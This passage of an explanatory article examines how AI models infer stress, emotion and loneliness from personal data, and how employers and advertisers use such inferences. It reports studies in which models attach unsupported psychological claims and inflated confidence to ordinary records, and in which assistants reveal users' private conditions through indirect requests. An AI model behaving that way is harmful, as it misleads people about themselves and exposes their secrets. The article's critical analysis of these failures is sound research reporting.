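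The example also assumes that we know who is severely stressed. Rohde and colleagues used a stress questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, and a common guideline treats 27 and above as high. Someone who scores 26 may feel much the same as someone who scores 27, and answering one question differently could put either of them on the other side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off would change the number of employees counted as stressed and the detector's apparent accuracy, even if nobody's feelings had changed.

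### When researchers assign the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding the labels in advance. In laboratory studies, they often give people a stressful task and label the recordings made during it as stress. *AnnoSense* (2025) points out that WESAD, a stress-detection dataset, classifies states by the experimental situation alone, without using the participants' own reports.

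In *Crouching Task, Hidden State*, Touati and Fekete (2026) examined what a model learns from such labels. They used 861 recordings of people resting, waiting, practising and doing mental arithmetic at three levels of difficulty. During the arithmetic, an on-screen reward shrank when people made mistakes. A classifier learned to recognise seven conditions from brain activity, heart and skin signals, eye movements, facial movements and posture.

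Adding eye-tracking data made the model much better at recognising the conditions, and eye movements alone worked about as well as all the signals together. But within a given condition, the eye-tracking data generally did not make the model's output correspond more closely to people's errors, missed answers or reaction times. People look at different parts of a screen during different tasks, so the model could recognise the task from their gaze without detecting how the task affected them.

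The comparison isn't perfect because Touati and Fekete tuned the two models separately instead of just removing the eye-tracking data from one. Performance is also an imperfect measure of stress. In the harder arithmetic tasks, people answered faster but made more mistakes, so speed and accuracy would lead to opposite conclusions about how well they were coping.

A second test partly avoids this problem because it includes people's own ratings. The researchers applied the classifier, without retraining it, to people tracking moving objects on a screen. Its output followed the average difficulty that people reported at each level of the task, but it did not reflect the difference when someone found one round harder than another at the same level. A stress monitor would need to detect such differences to be useful to Marta.

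Some benchmarks not only assign the answers but also invent the people, so researchers can determine everything about their lives. *SenWorld* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a day in Beijing for 16 people and their phones. The answer to each of its 717 test questions is a specific phone record, such as a call or text message. An assistant already in commercial use found the right record for 98.9% of the questions. All eight errors involved calls or text messages, and they often occurred because the assistant had to work out who "my wife" was or whether the user had sent or received a message.

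Such a test can show whether an assistant finds the right record and doesn't confuse one person with another. Zhou and colleagues explicitly limit it to objective properties, so the 98.9% isn't evidence that the assistant understands feelings. The simulated records are also simpler than real ones. In their comparison, real text messages averaged 114 characters and simulated ones 53.

*LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes questions about feelings. It uses a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to simulate a year in the lives of ten people, with calls, messages, photos, notes and health records. The best of three memory systems answered 55.2% of 2,003 questions correctly. One question is about how a woman called Ma Xiulan felt when she first looked after her neighbour's cat on her own. The expected answer is that she was a little nervous and clumsy but managed the task. One system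 answered that she was happy and pleasantly surprised, which was marked wrong.

As in P-ContextBench, the expected answer is whatever a language model wrote about a fictional person. When the simulated phone data didn't contain enough evidence to answer a question, the researchers generated more. Only 30 questions, or 1.5%, are deliberately unanswerable. In real archives, evidence about someone's feelings may be missing far more often, and researchers can't add it afterwards.

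The health records have a similar limitation. The simulation generated them partly from each person's daily emotions and stress, so any link between stress and sleep reflects the language model's assumptions about how people behave. If the simulated people sleep badly when stressed, a system that treats bad sleep as a sign of stress will do well on these records, but that success wouldn't carry over to someone who sleeps longer when stressed.

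Invented people could still help test whether a model declines to judge someone's state when the evidence is insufficient. Researchers could create two versions of Marta, one stressed and one relaxed, and give both the same emails, calendar and photos. A model that confidently called either version stressed would be going beyond the evidence. The test wouldn't require any assumption about how stress usually shows, because the files would be identical.

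## How models move from evidence to claims about a person's mind

A model that calls Marta stressed will usually give its reasons if asked, and the reasons make it possible to check where the claim goes beyond the evidence. Suppose it writes four sentences about her message on Thursday night:

| Sentence | What it is | Support in her files |
|---|---|---|
| "Marta messaged a friend at 2:07 a.m." | Observation | The message and its time stamp |
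| "People who write at that hour often sleep badly." | Generalisation about behaviour | None, though research on other people might support it |
| "She is lying awake worrying about her report." | Claim about feeling | None |
| "Confidence: 85%." | Stated confidence | None |

The second sentence may be true of people in general, but Marta could have been on her way home from a concert. The third sentence claims, without support, that she was in bed, that she was worried, and that the report was the reason. Her files contain a deadline and a late message but nothing that connects them, such as a message saying "can't sleep, this report is killing me". Her short email and postponed meeting don't connect them either, because treating each one as evidence of worry requires a separate generalisation.

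The model may have generated the 85% as plausible text, just as it did the other sentences, even though the figure looks calculated. Ding and colleagues found that models made similar jumps from messages to feelings when reasoning about adolescents.

### Explaining a bad day

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such jumps. They call it epistemic overreach when an explanation, even a true one, implies more than the evidence can justify.

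One study used phone data and self-reports from StudentLife, GLOBEM and the four-year Dartmouth study CollegeExperience to pick 829 cases in which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. Three small models explained each case from three days of data, first with only activity, sleep and mood, then with phone use and signs of social contact added, and finally with context such as location or deadlines.

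For each amount of data, one prompt asked only what might have caused the unusual day. A stricter prompt told the model to use only the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observations from interpretations, and express uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each of the resulting 14,922 explanations by answering 16 yes-or-no questions about unsupported causes, ignored gaps in the data, excessive certainty, timing errors, and unsupported psychological or medical conclusions.

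With the simple prompt, the answer was "yes", indicating a problem, for 13.9% to 16.8% of the questions, depending on the dataset, or two to three problems per explanation. Problems were most common on the questions about causes (29.5% to 39.4%), followed by those about certainty (23.2% to 26.3%) and psychological or medical conclusions (16.7% to 22.0%). The models almost never got the order of events wrong. They typically described the day correctly and then added claims of stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

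The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers with the simple prompt and with the stricter one.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 → 6.6 | 5.4 → 4.2 | 9.0 → 6.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.0 → 14.8 | 15.5 → 12.7 | 13.7 → 12.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 21.4 → 8.0 | 20.7 → 8.0 | 20.0 → 8.2 |

The stricter prompt reduced overreach by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset, but most of the reduction came from GPT-5-nano. Giving the models more data reduced overreach less reliably. On GLOBEM with the simple prompt, the full data lowered Llama's overreach score from 12.3% to 1.6% but raised GPT-5-nano's from 19.3% to 21.5%. An extra fact can make guessing unnecessary, but it can also give a model material for an unsupported explanation. Overreach scores were highest overall on StudentLife, which includes the students' own deadlines.

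Zhu and colleagues point out that even a cautious phrase like "may suggest stress" overreaches if the data contain no evidence of stress.

The simple prompt asked for a cause, which encouraged overreach, although people do ask assistants such questions. The days were also less unusual than they sound. If a student's daily values follow a bell curve, about one day in six falls at least one standard deviation below average, and many of those days have no particular cause. For those days, "nothing in the data explains it" would have been a good answer.

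The grading is less certain than the number of explanations suggests. Two of the researchers independently graded 100 explanations, and for 75 of them they agreed on whether there was any overreach. They don't report how well they agreed with Claude. Some of the explanations that overreached may also have been right, because nobody knew the true cause of a bad day.

### Asking the same question again

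If a model guesses beyond its evidence, it might guess differently when given the same evidence again. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested this with 15 anonymised contact-centre calls, divided into 552 segments. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the recordings with accurate transcripts and scored each segment on 213 measures, including emotion, engagement and style of thinking. Each model did this four times with identical input.

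The researchers calculated the repeatability of each measure with a formula from psychological testing. For four runs it is

repeatability = (B − W) ÷ (B + 3W)

B reflects how much the scores differ between segments, and W reflects how much the four runs differ on the same segment. If the runs always agree, W is 0 and repeatability is 1. For repeatability to reach .90, the level the researchers call excellent, B has to be at least 37 times as large as W.

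Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a repeatability of .90 on 59% of the measures, GPT-4o audio on 41% and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 22%. Only 31 of the 213 measures (14.6%) reached it in all three models. Emotion measures were less repeatable. Of the 64, three reached .90 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and four with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4o audio, the paper reports eight in one place and 24 in another. Measures that only required counting, such as the length of an utterance, were highly repeatable, so repeatability was highest where the models had the least to interpret.

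A repeatable measure could still give different scores in different models. Of the 31 highly repeatable measures, only nine had nearly identical values in all three models. Averaging the four runs raised the number of highly repeatable measures to 89, but only 19 of those had nearly identical values across the models.

The threshold is strict, since a measure that scored .91 in two models and .89 in the third would fail it. Fifteen calls are also a narrow sample. But a company that adapts its replies during a call would use a single run of one model, and for most of these measures that run does not reliably predict another model's result.

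A score can pass the test and still be wrong. A model that treats every two-line email as irritated will call Marta irritated on Monday every time someone asks. Developers can make answers more consistent by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Krzemińska and colleagues set it to 0.3, and lowering it to zero would make the answers more alike without improving the judgment behind them.

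Agreement between models is somewhat better evidence, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are right 93% of the time (0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³)). If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 70% of the time.

Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share errors. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts the first model's own. Three models may agree about Marta because they share an assumption about short emails.

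### Disgust, anger and the inside of a model

Researchers can trace some errors to causes inside a model. Each layer of the model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. The list is hard to interpret because a single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list using only a few components at a time, called features, from a large set. Because few features are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a particular kind of personal loss.

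In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) applied this method to seven open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used 9,870 texts whose writers had labelled their own emotions, and each model had to choose between anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust.

The researchers first looked for features that were strongly active when a text carried a particular label. Because a feature may be active alongside an emotion without affecting the answer, they then switched these features off one at a time and measured how much the model's score for that emotion changed. About 251 features per model mainly affected particular emotions, and switching off a whole group in a late layer could change up to about 80% of the correct answers.

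Fear depended on a few features with strong effects, while disgust depended on many weak ones. Disgust and anger shared 12% of their combined features, more than any other pair, and the strength of their features rose and fell together across texts (a correlation of .48). When the researchers copied the activity of disgust features into the models' processing of texts about other emotions, the models often changed their answer to "anger". Surprise had strong features of its own, but joy features tended to be active at the same time.

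The models were worst at recognising disgust and surprise. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was .42 for disgust and .32 for surprise, compared with .73 to .82 for fear, joy and sadness.

Amplifying the disgust features raised the score for disgust to about .6 and left most other emotions unchanged. Doing the same for surprise made the models detect surprise in texts about other emotions. Using labelled examples to learn a separate multiplier for each feature raised F1 to .68 for disgust and .47 for surprise, and raised the average over all six emotions from .60 to .70. On two other collections of text, the average rose by only five or six points, to .46 and .49. Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, was enough to bring the average on the main collection to about .66.

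Some of the overlap between disgust and anger may be real. Someone who finds a colleague's behaviour disgusting is often also angry, but a test that accepts only "disgust" counts "anger" as an error. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the models consistently leaned towards "anger".

The experiments explain how a model classifies emotion that a text already expresses. Amplifying a feature can stop a model from misclassifying disgust as anger, but it can't add information about the evening Marta wrote "Are you awake?" The test also required the models to choose one of six emotions, so they couldn't answer that a text didn't reveal an emotion.

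### Interpretations that people recognise

A system that only reported its observations would be of limited use. It could say that Marta moved a meeting, but not suggest that she puts off conversations about late work, even if that were true and helpful. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Latticing* that personal assistants should infer why people do things, and that this takes many observations.

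One system takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days, and a model turns them into short factual observations. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, looks for observations that repeat, conflict or seem to reflect the same motive, and writes an interpretation of each group. One observation can support several interpretations. The system then repeats the process on interpretations from different days, which helps it tell a lasting pattern from a single bad afternoon. Every interpretation stays linked to the observations that support it.

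An existing method described one participant as using a particular website to time his work sessions. Behavior Latticing inferred that his use of productivity tools reflects an intention to work but is often a reaction to tasks that have already piled up.

Nine people gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to 3:

| Question | Behavior Latticing | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
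| Does it reveal who I am, and not only what I do? | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is it accurate? | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth is large, but it partly reflects the methods' design, since one was designed to find motives and the other mostly reports facts and habits. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = .08). With nine participants, that is weak support for the paper's conclusion that greater depth did not reduce accuracy.

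Some people felt the system had inferred something new about them. One participant in a follow-up study said it "would take a therapist multiple meetings with me to reach this conclusion". Another knew that he checked Instagram likes, programming rankings and other people's salaries, but had never connected these habits. The system inferred from them that he judges himself by external measures.

The Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept general statements as descriptions of themselves in particular, could also explain such reactions. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines Chinese social media users who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes, and largely attributes their frequent claims of high accuracy to this effect. Similarly, many students would probably agree that they compare themselves with others. As with PRIVA-SEE, nobody checked whether participants would also accept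 statements written about somebody else.

The mistakes participants caught came from overinterpretation and from too little data. The system treated one man's cooking with friends as a problem for his research, which made him briefly wonder whether his life was in disarray. He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but not that this was bad. For another participant, the system had data only from her spring break and took what she did then as typical.

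There is some evidence that the interpretations are useful even if some are false. In the follow-up study, 12 other people rated actions that an assistant proposed for their own tasks. Actions based on the interpretations scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds of action scored 4.87 for usefulness on the task itself.

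Zhu and colleagues' rubric would probably count many of these interpretations as overreach, yet the people concerned mostly accepted them. These results are compatible because the rubric measures whether the evidence supports a claim, while acceptance measures whether the person agrees with it. People can also think over and correct a motive when an assistant suggests it to them, but they have no chance to do so when an employer reads the same interpretation without asking them.

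### When a model should decline to guess

A model could make weak inferences less harmful by attaching an accurate level of confidence to them. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) describes a model as calibrated if roughly a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct.

Suppose a model says of 50 people that they are stressed, with 90% confidence each time. If it is calibrated, it is right about 45 of them. Suppose it is actually right about 35, or 70%. Now let a correct guess be worth 1 point, a wrong one cost 4, and declining count as 0. A guess is then worthwhile only if

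probability of being right > 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

| | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated at 90% | 45 | 5 | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| Says 90%, is right 70% of the time | 35 | 15 | 35 − 60 = −25 |
| Declines every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident model should have declined all 50 times, but its stated confidence was above the threshold, so it guessed. Calibration alone isn't enough either. In the company where one employee in ten is severely stressed, a model that gave everyone a 10% probability would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the employees who need support.

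*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three forms of model confidence: the probability a model assigns to its own output, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging. One can be well calibrated while another is not, and users mostly see the last two. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence in wrong answers to a compact group of components inside models, and intervening on those components improved calibration.

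A model labelling emotions should also be less certain when the text is ambiguous. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times and compared the spread of their answers with the spread among human readers. The correlation was only .20 to .24, while a much smaller model trained on labelled comments from the same collection reached .47. The large models matched human readers best on emotions with obvious words, such as gratitude, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval. Adjusting the models' answers afterwards brought them up to 14% closer to the human ones. The study compared the models with readers, so it doesn't show how well they identified what the writers felt.

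Most emotion tests can't show whether a model would decline to name an emotion. The prompts in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, require exactly one emotion. The paper labels some answers "unknown", but these are words outside the expected list or answers in the wrong format.

Researchers have tested abstention, or declining to answer, on other kinds of question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores separately whether a model detects that a necessary condition is missing and whether it declines to answer, since a model can detect the gap and answer anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that training can make models better at abstaining. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether models can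 tell when a missing record justifies the answer "no" and when it only justifies "unknown". A model mistakes "unknown" for "no" if it finds no complaints in Marta's messages and concludes that she is fine.

Declining to answer may be harder in Marta's case than in these tests, because her files are full of material that seems relevant to stress, whereas a problem that lacks a necessary number is visibly incomplete. The closest test for personal states is Zhu and colleagues' stricter prompt, which told models to acknowledge what was missing. It reduced unsupported claims but didn't eliminate them, and the scores don't show how often a model declined to answer. Researchers therefore still largely haven't measured how often current models decline to guess stress or loneliness when they should.

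### How a guess becomes a stored fact

Developers can allow a model to leave parts of a person's profile blank. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates 22 characteristics from conversation, including loneliness and mood, and instructs the model to leave a field empty when the evidence is insufficient. The system can also give a set of possible answers instead of one. It first checks how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer in cases where that answer is known. It then keeps every answer above a probability cut-off, chosen so that the set includes the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

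The sets contained the correct answer in 92.1% to 97.6% of cases. That is informative only if the sets are small, because a set with every possible answer is never wrong. If Marta's set for loneliness contains "low", "medium" and "high", it gives no information about how lonely she is. The method also needs known answers from people similar to the new users, which are scarce for states like loneliness.

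Other developers keep weak guesses and mark them as weak. For example, one prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) encourages a model to infer even implied characteristics of a user, but to assign them lower confidence.

In *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for chatbots, something the user has stated starts with a confidence of .60 to .70, and an inferred mood or trait with .50 to .59. Confidence in an inferred mood or trait falls if no support appears. If support does appear, the system raises it:

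new confidence = old confidence + strength of evidence × (1 − old confidence)

At .80, the guess becomes a "fact". Later contradictions can lower its confidence, but it never becomes a guess again.

Suppose such a system stores "Marta sleeps badly" with a confidence of .55 after her message to the friend. She writes to the same friend at night twice more, and a language model rates the strength of each new message as evidence at .4. The confidence rises to .73 and then to .84, and the system now treats the guess as a fact. But if the friend works nights and Marta likes to stay up late, all three messages have the same innocent explanation, and the later two add no new evidence about her sleep.

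## What organisations do with inferred states, and who is harmed

Suppose Marta's assistant has stored "sleeps badly" as a fact after her three late messages to a friend. The claim affects her only when the assistant uses it to book her a hotel room, or when somebody else obtains it and decides that she is a good customer for sleeping pills or a poor candidate for promotion.

News about such uses often mixes products already in use, products a company has announced, and ideas from patent applications. A patent application shows what a company's engineers thought of and wanted to protect, but many applications never lead to a product.

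| Use | How far along it is | What the system works out |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that watch truck drivers | In use | Fatigue and inattention, from the face |
| Headsets that track cashiers' politeness | Rollout announced | Whether they said "please" and "thank you" |
| Ads that draw on connected emails and photos | Allowed by Google's policy since 16 October 2026 | In Google's own examples, facts such as a hotel booking |
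| A wearable that follows its owner's emotions | Patent application by Meta | Happiness, sadness or stress, from the voice |
| A loneliness score for an insurer, from someone's private archive | Possible with existing models | A latent state |

### Mood monitoring at work

Most workplace monitoring records activity. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) cites research firm Gartner's estimate that about 60% of large companies use software to track things like keystrokes, screen activity and location. An employer could use such a log to infer stress or boredom, but keeping the log doesn't mean that anyone has done so.

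The same article reports that trucking companies install cameras with software from Visage Technologies, which analyses drivers' faces to infer fatigue or lost concentration. A driver whose eyes keep closing is very probably tired, and detecting this may prevent a crash, whereas a frown in an office meeting has many more possible explanations and detecting it matters much less.

Burger King announced a chatbot called Patty for employees' headsets, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). It tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you", and warns them when a soda fountain is running low. These features monitor words and equipment, so a manager who concludes from a low count of courtesies that a cashier is unhappy or unfriendly is making that inference himself.

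Software for reading workplace messages is more developed than the patents suggest. In 2024 the broadcaster CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, whose software analyses employees' chats, including their sentiment. Aware said its sentiment reports covered groups of employees and named no one. Averaging across a group is a safer use of a weak signal because individual errors partly cancel out, though in a team of four the average may still reveal a lot about each person.

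Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat. In the article, Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, which sells employee surveys, says that secrecy turns listening into monitoring. Telling employees about the software would at least let them object, but they may still be unable to refuse it, and its readings could still be wrong.

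More companies may start using data on how people feel at work. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among those interested, and cites patent records as evidence.

### Advertising from emails, photos and chats

Until October 2026, Google's privacy policy ruled out personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The version of 16 October adds an exception for people who choose to make such data available to other Google services that support personalised ads. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) quotes the old and new wording.

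The main way to do that is Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Google's assistants use a person's own files. In Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, the company presented it as an option for paying subscribers, who could connect Gmail and Photos to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. It has since reached many more countries. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by the Taiwanese community anoni.net, reconstructs from Google's help pages what happens next:

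1. The user connects Gmail or Photos once, which opens them to all Search services, including Maps, Shopping and the Discover news feed.
2. When she asks a question, Google's models look through relevant emails and photos and produce summaries, excerpts and inferences.
3. Google may use this material to answer her, and "that same info may be used to show you ads".

Google stresses publicly that ads will not be based directly on the inbox or the photo library. That would still be true if ads were based on inferences from emails. Such an inference can be more sensitive than the email itself. Marta's restaurant receipts, for example, reveal little until a model infers from them that she has started to eat alone.

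Google's examples involve explicit facts, such as a hotel booking that leads to suggestions for things to do nearby. They don't show that Google infers stress or loneliness to sell ads. The company also doesn't personalise ads based on sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation and health. It is less clear whether this exclusion would cover a period of loneliness.

The change affects only people who connect their apps, and *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) explains how to disconnect them. Sood also points out that someone may be happy for Google to use her data to answer a question but not to choose her ads, yet one connection can lead to both. Ghedin adds that Google so often urges people to try its AI features that they can easily share something without noticing.

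Disconnecting an app doesn't remove what Google has already derived from it. According to a Google help page from before the change, material in a user's search history stays there, and Google can still use it to train models, until she deletes it separately. Human reviewers see some of the summaries and inferences after Google takes steps to remove personal information. The summary of a short email, such as Marta's two sentences to her manager, may simply be the email itself.

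Different rules apply to Gemini, Google's separate assistant. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if that changes. If Marta mentioned her sleepless nights in two Google products on the same evening, only one of the conversations might affect her ads.

Earlier, in October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to select the posts and ads they see. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about topics such as religion, politics, sexual orientation or health for ads. Like Google's example, Meta's involves an interest the person has stated, and inferring a hidden mood would go further.

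### Meta's patent application

*Meta's Social Media Empire Is Under Siege* (Gil, 2026) reports that Meta applied in late 2025 to patent a fitness-coaching device that could listen to its user continuously. The device would detect laughter, sighs and tone of voice and connect them with times, places and activities. Over time, it could work out when and where the user usually seems happy, sad, stressed or relaxed. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) adds that the system would transcribe speech and analyse its pace, pauses and breathing.

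*Meta专利曝光AI情绪追踪可穿戴设备* (DoNews) reports that Meta's filing explicitly mentions using the data for ad targeting, and that the device could listen at set times for signs that the user is taking medication. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company often files patents to disclose concepts it may never implement. Some headlines, such as Toohey's (2026) *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings*, say the idea is already patented, while Gil describes a patent application.

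Unlike most research systems, the design rightly compares a person with herself over weeks, which is how one would detect an unusually bad day. But models are poor at recognising felt emotion from tone, and a device that never asked its wearer how she felt would have no way to correct its mistakes. For example, it could record Marta's Thursday sighs for a year without detecting that they happen when she climbs the stairs to choir practice.

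### When a correct guess gets out

A correct guess can harm someone by revealing something they chose to keep private. An assistant can enable such a guess without stating the secret. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but the colleague who arranges the trip can guess it from these requests.

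Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They built ten fictional users, each with 27 harmless entries in the assistant's memory, and added three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute. The ten attributes included pregnancy, insomnia, Judaism, Islam and financial distress. The assistant then answered ordinary requests about hotels, transport, meals and a work schedule, and a second model guessed the user's private attributes from the reply alone.

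The study counts a leak only if the task didn't require the sensitive information. It also corrects for lucky guesses by repeating everything without the three records:

leakage = share guessed with the sensitive records − share guessed without them

The researchers sampled five replies for each case and counted the case as a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. The table shows how often a reply named the attribute outright, and the leakage when the second model had to guess the attribute correctly on its first try. One prompt asked for a personalised reply, and the other also told the assistant not to overshare.

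| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

With the privacy prompt, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but a reader could still guess it in 13% to 21% of cases. Many of the clues were requests that nobody had told the assistants to make, such as blackout curtains or a room away from the elevators for insomnia, and pasteurised food and access to a restroom for pregnancy. Raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high only reduced its leak rate with the privacy prompt from 24.8% to 23.9%.

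Removing the names of the attributes from the memory records, while leaving details such as insulin and glucose monitors, didn't help much either. Leakage from GPT-6.1 Sol under the privacy prompt was 20.6%, compared with 21.0% before. A filter that searches a memory for the word "diabetes" would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

The rate for a single reply is probably between 5% and 21%. It would be 21% if the same cases leak every time, and about 5% if leaks occur at random, since 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.21 gives p ≈ 0.05. The test may also overstate the risk because the second model was told to look for private attributes, which most hotel clerks don't do. On the other hand, an assistant that handles someone's correspondence writes to the same colleagues many times, so the rate over several replies may be more realistic.

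The privacy prompt barely reduced usefulness. GPT-6.1 Sol met all the necessary requirements in 94.8% of cases with it and 95.1% without it. Huang and colleagues suggest that assistants could meet the remaining needs more discreetly, for instance by asking whether a room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine, or could check with the user before sending a revealing reply.

InferPriv gave its assistants true records, but an assistant with a false entry would presumably behave the same way. If Marta's assistant has wrongly stored "sleeps badly", it may message a colleague to ask for a quiet room when her firm sends her to a conference, and he will conclude that she has trouble sleeping. She may never see the message.

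### What a conversation about feelings reveals

People reveal more when they go to a chatbot for support. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used 240 profiles from an American health survey, 80 each with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person in the profile and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. The researchers told Claude to treat personal information as private and to deflect questions that felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

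On average, the model guessed about nine of the 21 attributes, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of those, so a single conversation exposed about a third of a profile. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one of the six mental-health attributes that the researchers considered most sensitive, and 45% revealed all six. In the worst case, its first and alternative guesses together described a 43-year-old woman in a medical profession who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had recently stopped seeing a counsellor.

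The results differ sharply between facts and states:

| Attribute | Conversations with a guess | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Past or present mental-health condition | 234 | 94.9% |
| Marital status | 107 | 93.5% |
| Currently in counselling | 226 | 88.9% |
| Level of distress (low, moderate or serious) | 230 | 64.8% |
| How often the person feels depressed | 152 | 50.7% |
| How often the person gets social or emotional support | 164 | 39.6% |

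Whether someone sees a counsellor comes up in conversation, but how much support they get is harder to tell, even when they talk about their troubles. GPT-5.4 guessed the level of support in 164 conversations, and its first guess was wrong in 99 of them.

Allowing three guesses raised the overall accuracy to 94.3%, but three guesses are a weak test for some attributes. Distress had only three possible levels, so three different guesses were certain to include the right one. For support, accuracy rose to 81.1%. If that question had five possible answers, as questions about frequency often do, three different random guesses would include the right one 60% of the time.

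The conversations are also synthetic, and Claude received each person's distress score with instructions to let it shape the mood of the chat. GPT-5.4 may therefore have detected how another model portrays distress. Wang and colleagues compared the conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine attributes on average, but the simulated people revealed their level of depression about three times as often as real clients, and their age and sex much less often. The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about ordinary biographical facts.

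Exposure hardly depended on how distressed the person was. With three guesses allowed, the average share of a profile exposed was 39.8% at low distress, 41.1% at moderate distress and 40.7% at serious distress.

Wang and colleagues cite research in which users assumed that their conversations with a chatbot had the same protection as a session with a therapist. That assumption could prove wrong if the company behind the chatbot were sold. For example, if a service that offers AI companions went bankrupt and a buyer acquired the stored conversations along with the software, people who had confided in a companion might have no say in who owned those conversations.

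### Acting on a wrong guess

Marta can correct a wrong address by showing the company a utility bill. But if her manager's software lists her as stressed and likely to leave, she can't disprove it the same way, because no document records those states. She can say she feels fine, but so would someone hiding stress, and good work on the report may only suggest that she is overworked.

Such errors would be common. In the company of 1,000 employees described earlier, a detector with respectable test results flagged 260 people, of whom 180 weren't severely stressed. There is much less public evidence about what happened to people after a wrong guess than about error rates, partly because those affected rarely learn that a guess played a role. For example, a manager can give the new delivery route to somebody else without mentioning the software.

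A stored guess can also change how an assistant responds to its user. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models responded differently to safety-related requests when told that a user had a mental-health condition. That may be right for someone who has the condition, but someone whose profile wrongly lists depression may get more guarded answers with no explanation. People may also believe what a system tells them about themselves. One man in the Behavior Latticing study briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked with friends.

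### A message timed to a weak moment

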